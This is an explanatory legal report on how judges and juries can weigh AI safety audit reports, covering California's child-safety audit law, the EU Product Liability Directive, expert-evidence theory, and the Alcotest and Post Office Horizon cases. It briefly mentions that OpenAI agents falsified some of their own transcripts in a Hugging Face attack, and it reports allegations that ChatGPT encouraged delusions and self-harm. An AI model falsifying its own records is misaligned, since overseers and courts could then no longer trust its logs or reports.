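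According to Bernard and Hendrix, the eight state attorneys general who sued OpenAI in October 2026 allege, among other things, that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. A delusion may develop over weeks of conversation, so a report based on thousands of single questions could be clean because the tests were too short for the problem to appear.

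The states also allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. An audit could hurt a developer facing that kind of claim if the developer had overstated what the audit covered. If a company tells parents that independent experts have audited its chatbot, but the experts looked only at weapons and hacking, the report would show that the advertisement was misleading.

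A report that is nearly useless as evidence of past harm may be more useful when a court decides what a developer must do next. If a state asks for an order requiring better safeguards, a recent audit of the current product could show that the developer has already improved them. The same report would be weak evidence about an older version a user talked to two years earlier.

An audit of catastrophic risks can be relevant to a lawsuit over a smaller loss if the same failure caused both the risk and the loss. In the invented Northmoor case, the auditor was checking controls against large cyberattacks, and the hospital's break-in was probably far too small to be a catastrophe. The skipped tests and late alerts are still relevant because proper testing and prompt alerts might have prevented the break-in.

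California has started to fill the gap for children with SB 1119, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 10, 2026, the day after he signed SB 813. Legislators named it Adam's Law after Adam Raine. According to Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws* (2026), it is the first law in the country to require independent child safety audits. It covers companion chatbots, meaning systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time. It exempts most workplace and customer-service bots.

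The National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* (2026) explains that operators that allow child users must have an audit by January 1, 2029, or before they first release the chatbot, whichever is later. They need another every two years and before any substantial change that increases the risk to children. They must send a summary to the state's attorney general and publish a shorter one. A family that wants the full report will therefore probably have to request it in discovery.

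Adam's Law also requires operators to have a protocol for responding to suicidal users and to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from encouraging self-harm. Children who suffer actual harm because an operator violated these requirements can sue under the law, and so can their parents. This right to sue doesn't cover the audit requirement, so a family could not win merely by showing that the operator skipped an audit.

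A clean report under this law would deserve real weight in a case like the Raines' if the auditor had tested long conversations with the version at issue in the case. It would be much weaker evidence in a suit over an adult's delusions, because the auditor would have examined risks to children.

### Europe's opposite approach

California considered protecting developers that could show a certificate. The European Union has instead made it easier for injured people to prove their case when the evidence is technical or the manufacturer holds it.

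The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, covers software, including AI systems, so a European claimant will not have to establish that a chatbot is a product. Like American strict liability, it doesn't require proof of carelessness. It covers medically recognized psychological harm as well as physical injury.

A claimant who presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets. This is a bigger change in Europe than it would be in the United States, because many European countries have nothing like American discovery. If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court must presume that the product was defective, and an AI developer that refused to hand over a relevant audit report could face that presumption.

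The court must also presume a defect if the claimant shows that the product broke a mandatory safety rule intended to prevent the kind of damage she suffered. This condition resembles the one for negligence per se. An audit report that documented the violation would help her meet it.

The most important presumption for AI cases applies when technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult, even after disclosure. The claimant then has to show only that a defect, or its causal link to her injury, is likely. This could matter a great deal in countries such as Germany, where a civil judge normally has to be convinced that a fact is true, not merely that it is probable.

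The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions, and a good audit could help it do so, but only if the audit addressed the alleged defect. External evaluations under the EU's code of practice concern systemic risks, so, like an Illinois audit in a suit over self-harm, they would often not address the defect.

As Hurwitz and Lu note, the EU's AI Act presumes that a system meeting official harmonized standards also meets the Act's requirements, as far as the standards cover them. This helps compliant companies in dealings with regulators. The Product Liability Directive has no matching presumption that such a system is free of defects. A court must take safety requirements into account, but a product can meet them and still be less safe than people are entitled to expect.

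Only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, so a hospital that lost patient records could not. The directive also leaves negligence claims to national law. In 2025 the European Commission abandoned a separate proposal that would have eased the burden of proof in negligence claims involving AI.

Member states have until December 9, 2026, to write the directive into national law, and it applies only to products placed on the market or put into service after that date. A substantial software update can count as a new product, so some existing chatbots may come under the directive fairly soon. If a country misses the deadline, claimants there generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company. Claims over older products remain under rules from 1985, which require the injured person to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them.

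## How can judges and juries without technical training use a report?

Courts call experts because judges and jurors lack certain knowledge. When the experts disagree, judges and jurors have to decide who is right, which seems to require the knowledge they lack. Suppose the hospital's expert testifies that the cyberattack tests Northmoor skipped would have exposed the danger in Tern 4.2, and Northmoor's expert testifies that they wouldn't have. Both experts are well qualified and sound confident, and jurors who have never tested an AI model must choose between them.

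Judge Learned Hand described the problem of laypeople judging expert evidence in 1901, and Cheng (2022), in *The Consensus Rule*, traces it back to ancient Greece. American courts usually try to solve it by having experts teach the jurors, who then decide for themselves. Cheng, a law professor at Vanderbilt, thinks a trial is far too short for that. He cites experiments in which judges admitted expert evidence at the same rate whether or not the study behind it was valid.

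### Is the choice arbitrary?

Brewer (1998), in *Scientific expert testimony and intellectual due process*, imagines that mathematicians disagree about whether Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem. Having a dozen non-mathematicians listen to both sides and decide would be an odd way to settle the dispute. Brewer argues that courts do something disturbingly close to this when they ask jurors to choose between scientists.

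Brewer argues that a person must understand the aims and methods of science to have a good reason for choosing one expert over another. Judges and jurors generally don't, so they go by credentials, reputation and demeanor. Brewer calls such a choice "epistemically arbitrary" because the juror may pick the right expert but has no good reason to think so. A verdict that depends heavily on that choice is often arbitrary too. Brewer thinks this violates a principle he calls intellectual due process, which requires courts to reason in a way that isn't arbitrary.

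Experts often disagree about what an AI safety audit shows. Suppose an auditor fails to get a model to write working attack code. One expert might testify that the model can't do it, and another that a better prompt would have worked. If a juror believes one of them for seeming calmer, that belief isn't based on evidence about the model.

But judges and jurors don't need to understand AI to follow much of the Northmoor report. For example, they can see that Northmoor ran the required tests weeks after it released Tern 4.2. Brewer's argument gives strong reason to doubt a juror's opinion about what those tests would have revealed, but little reason to doubt her belief that Northmoor ran them late. A good audit report helps a court mainly by turning questions about AI into questions about dates, counts and whether a company broke its promises.

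Judges aren't necessarily better than jurors at evaluating technical evidence. Beecher-Monas, a law professor, argues that many judges avoid the science and use rules of convenience instead. As a result, she writes, they exclude uncontroversial evidence and admit evidence with no scientific basis. A judge assessing an AI audit might invent a similar rule, such as requiring at least 1,000 test conversations, even when all of them were too short to reveal the problem.

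### Signs that an expert is reliable

In *Experts*, the philosopher Goldman (2001) is more hopeful. He accepts that a novice usually can't evaluate an expert's reasons, but thinks the novice may still have grounds for believing that one of two experts has better reasons. He considers five kinds of evidence: how the experts argue, how many other experts agree with them, how other experts rate them, what interests they have, and how often they have been right before.

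If one expert in a debate answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, Goldman treats this as a sign that the first has greater expertise, though not a conclusive one. Speed and polish are much worse signs, because lawyers coach witnesses. If a written audit includes the developer's objections and the auditor's replies, jurors can check, without being distracted by anyone's manner, whether the auditor answered them.

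Counting the experts who agree can mislead a juror, because some may have relied on others' conclusions. Suppose an auditor would approve a safe model 90% of the time and a dangerous one 30% of the time. Her approval is three times as likely if the model is safe, so a juror who began with a 50% estimate that the model is safe should move to 75%. If a second, equally good auditor works independently and also approves, the juror should move to 90%. But if the second auditor adopts the first one's conclusion, the juror should stay at 75%.

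Goldman shows that even a second auditor who agrees with the first only 80% of the time adds no evidence by agreeing, if he is equally likely to agree whether the first auditor is right or wrong. Frontier AI has few evaluators, and they may share the same blind spots, so three approving reports might be worth little more than one.

Credentials also reflect agreement among experts, since other experts award them. They would help a juror more if AI auditing were an established profession with agreed standards. California's registry won't make up for the lack of one, because the state will register auditors without endorsing them.

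An expert's interests are easier for a juror to understand. Goldman cites research in which 38% of nonprofit-sponsored studies of new cancer drugs reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. But he warns that a bias can affect a whole field, and that novices will struggle to detect it. Nearly everyone who understands frontier models has worked for a developer, depends on one for access, or has publicly warned about the danger, so a juror who disregarded all of them would have few experts left to rely on.

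Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. An ordinary person can't predict whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there that day can see whether the astronomers were right. AI auditors could build similar records by making predictions that others can check, such as how often a safeguard will fail over the next six months. This won't work for catastrophes that have never happened. Goldman concedes that jurors can't research a witness's record themselves, so the lawyers would have to present it.

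*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a more recent philosophical paper, criticizes Goldman's approach. It accepts that novices have little hope of settling the issue themselves, but questions whether judging the experts instead will reliably lead them to a better justified belief. That criticism seems right when two careful auditors disagree about how likely a model is to cause a catastrophe. Goldman's signs are more useful when one side's expert is plainly worse, which is common in litigation.

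### Following the consensus

Cheng proposes that jurors decide whether the relevant scientific community believes, for example, that a drug causes a disease, rather than decide for themselves whether it does. If the community does believe it, his proposed Rule 702A would treat the fact as established. Experts would still testify, but about what their field thinks. Jurors are much better at judging whether a witness has described other people's views accurately than at judging whether those views are correct.

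Cheng's rule would bind jurors on the facts themselves. The older general-acceptance test, which some states still use, mostly concerns an expert's methods and leaves jurors free to reject the evidence they hear. Cheng's rule would not extend to value judgments. Scientists could establish that a safeguard fails in one conversation out of 300, but jurors would still decide whether a reasonable company would have sold the product.

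If no consensus exists, Cheng would leave the question to jurors, as courts do now. He thinks this should trouble nobody, since a court can't do much better than a coin flip when experts are divided. Where experts have formed established schools of thought, he would have jurors choose one rather than invent their own theory.

In AI safety, that exception would cover most of the important questions. Experts don't agree on how to measure the risk of a catastrophe or how much testing is enough. Even METR's team disagreed about parts of its assessment of Anthropic's research. It is also hard to say who belongs to the relevant community. If most of its members work for developers, a rule of deference could let defendants as a group decide what counts as true.

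Cheng's rule could still settle some useful facts about testing. Few specialists would probably dispute that a failed attempt to elicit an ability doesn't prove the model lacks it, or that results for one version may not hold for the next. Jurors who found that specialists agreed would have to accept both points, so Northmoor's expert could not present a clean result as proof of safety. This would give jurors more guidance than they usually get, though less than Cheng hopes for in other fields.

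Cheng also suggests that courts might sometimes delay a decision until experts agree. This would be a bad idea for most AI lawsuits, because the injured person would have to wait, and the developer might retire the model and delete the logs before experts agreed.

### The breath-testing machine in New Jersey

In New Jersey, a driver with a blood alcohol level of 0.08% is guilty of drunk driving without any other proof of impairment, so a machine's reading can be enough to convict. Twenty defendants challenged the state's new machine, the Alcotest 7110, before the Supreme Court of New Jersey in *State v. Jane H. Chun, et al* (2008).

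The justices appointed Michael Patrick King, a retired appellate judge, as special master to hear the evidence and report back to them. They also told him to name an independent expert, but after consulting the lawyers he decided he didn't need one, according to a repost of his report, *alcotest breath machine* (2008). He heard 13 witnesses over four months and found the machine reliable, provided several changes were made.

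In *State v. Chun*, the manufacturer, Draeger, had refused to let the defendants see its source code, so King had to rely on "black box" tests, in which technicians give the breath-testing machine vapor with a known amount of alcohol and check its reading. The justices of the Supreme Court of New Jersey saw the logic in this, since a machine that keeps giving the right reading probably works. But because the defendants' constitutional rights were at stake, the justices wanted more evidence than these tests. When Draeger later joined the case, they sent it back to King so that outside reviewers could examine the code. Their order limited the review to whether two versions of the software reliably analyzed, recorded and reported breath tests.

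The machine takes at least two breath samples and measures each once with infrared light and once with a fuel cell. If the four readings are too far apart, it requires a third sample.

| Problem | Effect | What the court ordered |
|---|---|---|
| A third sample produces six readings, but the software had room for only four | The machine could overlook the lowest reading and report a higher one | Fix the code, and recalculate every pending result based on three samples |
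| The state had doubled the permitted spread between readings | Some drivers did not get a third test | Restore the narrower range, and exclude readings outside it as automatic proof of guilt |
| Someone had switched off the detection of catastrophic errors | The machine would probably have frozen | Switch it back on |
| A formula raised the fuel-cell reading to compensate for the cell's age | A small increase, which the court considered sound | Recalibrate every six months instead of every year |
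| The defendants' expert alleged thousands of programming errors | No evidence that they caused wrong results | Nothing |

The court also ordered the state to lock the software so that only Draeger could change it, to print the software version on every result, and to give detailed public notice of revisions. Draeger had to offer training to defense lawyers and their experts at a reasonable price. Prosecutors had to hand over 12 documents about the machine's condition and calibration.

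The justices did this without learning to program. They attached worksheets that let anyone check an old result with arithmetic. One example has four readings: 0.089, 0.080, 0.091 and 0.084. Their average is 0.086, so under the court's rule every reading must fall between 0.081 and 0.091. The 0.080 reading is too low, so a prosecutor can't use the result as automatic proof of guilt. The machine would have accepted the result under the doubled range.

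The justices also found a sensible way to test the most suspicious part of the code. The defendants feared that the fuel-cell formula was secretly raising readings to match the infrared ones. The justices reasoned that if this were true, the fuel-cell reading would never be higher than the infrared reading, but the records contained many cases in which it was higher.

The review had serious weaknesses, however. Neither outside reviewer noticed the fuel-cell formula, and King learned about it only because he summoned Draeger's programmer, who mentioned it near the end of his testimony. The doubled range shows that a technical error in a judicial opinion can end up in a product. A trial court had accidentally described a range twice as wide as the law allowed, and the state had Draeger reprogram the machine to take advantage of the mistake, even though the state's forensic director knew the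 arithmetic was wrong.

Draeger's own expert found the memory error, and the programmer admitted he was responsible for it. A judge can safely give weight to a witness who volunteers evidence against his own side, even if she can't follow the code. The defendants' expert had an obvious reason to exaggerate, and the court discounted his claims because he couldn't connect them to any wrong result.

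The court's findings also had to be kept up to date. In 2013 the state asked to keep using the old software, arguing that the new version would make its central database of test results unusable, according to Midpage's case summary *State v. Chun* (2013). In 2018 the justices considered what happens when someone skips a thermometer check during calibration. A New Jersey Courts document on the case explains that the readings can be correct only if the test solution is at the right temperature. The state then replaced the machine with a newer model. The Supreme Court of New Jersey's *State of New Jersey v. Colleen A. Cunningham* (2023) sent the new model to a special master too, because the 2008 decision covered only the old one.

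An AI developer may change its product every few weeks, so a court can't spend two years reviewing each version. AI auditors also have no reference standard equivalent to a vapor with a known amount of alcohol, at least for questions such as whether a model would help someone build a weapon. But the court's orders to print the version on every record and announce every change would work for AI without any scientific consensus.

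### The Post Office and Horizon

English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless someone produces evidence to the contrary. Until 2000, a prosecutor who wanted to use computer records had to prove that the computer was working properly. Parliament repealed that requirement after the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, concluded that it had become impractical.

The timing was bad because the Post Office was introducing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office often blamed the person who ran it. British courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon data. The accused needed evidence of a fault to overcome the presumption that the system worked, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held the records. At Seema Misra's trial in 2010, a Fujitsu engineer defended the system, while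 her expert never received all the data he asked for. The jury convicted Misra, who was pregnant, of stealing about £74,000, and she went to prison.

A court first examined the system thoroughly in a civil case, *Bates v Post Office*, brought by about 550 branch operators. By then both sides' experts had access to Fujitsu's records of known errors, which the Post Office had resisted disclosing. In December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser, sitting without a jury, found that the version of Horizon in use until 2010 was not remotely robust. He described the Post Office's denials as "the 21st century equivalent of maintaining that the earth is flat." He also found that bugs could cause shortfalls in branch accounts and that Fujitsu's staff could change those accounts remotely.

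The Post Office had settled the case days earlier for £57.75 million, most of which went to the claimants' legal and funding costs. The Court of Appeal overturned 39 convictions in 2021, and Parliament cleared hundreds more people by statute in 2024.

Parliament left in place the presumption that computers work correctly. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to reform it. The request did not itself change the law, and it covered only criminal cases, so it did not help anyone suing an AI developer. A group of British lawyers and computer scientists has proposed a sensible alternative, under which anyone who relies on computer evidence should first disclose the system's known errors and any audits of it.

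The main difference was that New Jersey made the state show that its machine was reliable, while England made the accused show that Horizon wasn't. A presumption that computers work is especially unsuitable for AI. In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents falsified some of their own transcripts, so even a log that looks normal may be wrong. An audit that documents such faults could give an English claimant the evidence she needs to overcome the presumption.

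### Help that a court can ask for

Under Rule 706, a federal judge can appoint a neutral expert, so she doesn't have to rely on the parties' experts. The neutral expert must tell both sides what he finds, and either side can question him under oath and call him at trial. In most civil cases the parties pay the expert's fee in the shares the judge sets. The judge also decides whether to tell the jurors that the court chose him.

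Judges rarely appoint neutral experts. In a Federal Judicial Center survey published in 1993, only about 20% of federal trial judges said they had ever appointed one, and about half of those had done so just once. Most thought appointments could be useful, but they said that few cases needed one, that they respected the parties' right to present their own evidence, and that neutral experts were hard to find and pay. Judges also often realized too late that they needed an expert. The survey is old, but appointments are still unusual.

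Neutral experts are harder to find in AI cases because so many candidates have ties to a developer. Jurors may also trust the court's expert too much. In the 1990s, a federal judge appointed four scientists to study whether silicone breast implants caused disease. They could review a large body of published research, but an expert who was asked whether Tern 4.2 was safe would have very little to review. The hospital's judge should ask a narrower question, such as what a sample of 60 alerts can show about the other 2,080. Many statisticians who don't depend on Northmoor could answer that.

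Special masters are useful when a dispute involves a lot of documents or code. A federal judge can appoint one under Rule 53 to supervise discovery. The master might, for example, read an unredacted audit report and decide which passages contain real trade secrets. But a master's power to find facts is limited, especially when the parties want a jury. The New Jersey approach is therefore better suited to questions for a judge, such as whether evidence is reliable enough to admit, than to the final question of whether Northmoor was careless.

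A cheaper option is a tutorial, in which both sides spend a few hours explaining the technology to the judge before she rules. Judges often hold tutorials in patent cases. In 2018 a federal judge in California held one on climate science in a suit against oil companies, and Chevron's lawyer accepted the main conclusions of the UN's climate panel. Lawyers in an AI case might similarly agree on how a safeguard works and argue only about whether it was adequate. But a tutorial can't resolve a real disagreement between experts, and a judge may overestimate how much she has learned from it.

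Judges can also read the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, which the Federal Judicial Center and the National Academies publish. The fourth edition, which came out at the end of 2025, includes a chapter on artificial intelligence that can explain how models work and what to ask an expert. There is no agreed standard for AI audits, so the manual can't supply one, and a printed guide to AI will go out of date quickly.

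An audit report could also carry a written warning, like the one the Wisconsin Supreme Court required in a 2016 case that Cen and colleagues describe. The court let judges consider a secret algorithm's estimate of whether a defendant would reoffend, but only with a notice that the method was proprietary, that it relied on data about groups, and that nobody had validated it on Wisconsin's population. But as Cen and colleagues point out, the warning didn't give the defendant the access he needed to find out whether those problems had affected his own score.

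### Six questions about an audit report

A judge can learn a good deal about a report without evaluating the science. She can ask the six questions in the table when she decides whether to admit it, and lawyers can put the same questions to the auditor in front of the jury. The answers in the table come from the fictional Northmoor report.

| Question | Answer | What it means for the hospital's case |
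|---|---|---|
| Who chose and paid the auditor? | Northmoor paid a fixed fee, and probably chose her too | Be cautious about "substantially complied"; the two criticisms are more believable |
| What was off limits? | The auditor could not copy records or take notes away | The hospital needs the original records from Northmoor |
| Which version did she test, and when? | She tested Tern 4.2 itself, but the report gives no test dates | Her tests may describe the product after Northmoor restricted the tool on November 2 |
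| What standard did she apply? | The Illinois Act and version 3 of Northmoor's own framework | Compliance doesn't show that the framework was strict enough |
| What did she find, and what did the developer fix? | Late tests and late alerts; Northmoor restricted the tool, but the report doesn't record whether it adopted her recommendations | The restriction came 23 days after the break-in |
| Who has re-checked the work? | Nobody, as far as the report shows | Another expert should repeat whatever matters most |

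Information missing from a report also matters. The report gives the date of Northmoor's own tests but not the dates of the auditor's. If she tested the model in December, the jurors could learn very little from a good result about the model on October 10. The hospital's lawyer can get the dates by asking one question at a deposition.

The judge shouldn't add up the answers like a score. Good answers are a reason to take a report seriously, but they don't show that its conclusions are correct. An auditor who was chosen by a regulator, had full access and tested the right version could still have used a test that was too easy. The outside reviewers in New Jersey were independent, had the source code and examined the right software, but still missed the fuel-cell formula. Bad answers are more informative, because a report on the wrong version is weak evidence however skilled the auditor was.

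The questions can also show a court where a little extra work would help. Nobody has re-checked the auditor's sample of 60 alerts, but the hospital doesn't need a better estimate of how many Northmoor opened late. If Northmoor still has its records for October 10, a paralegal could look up when someone opened each alert from that day.
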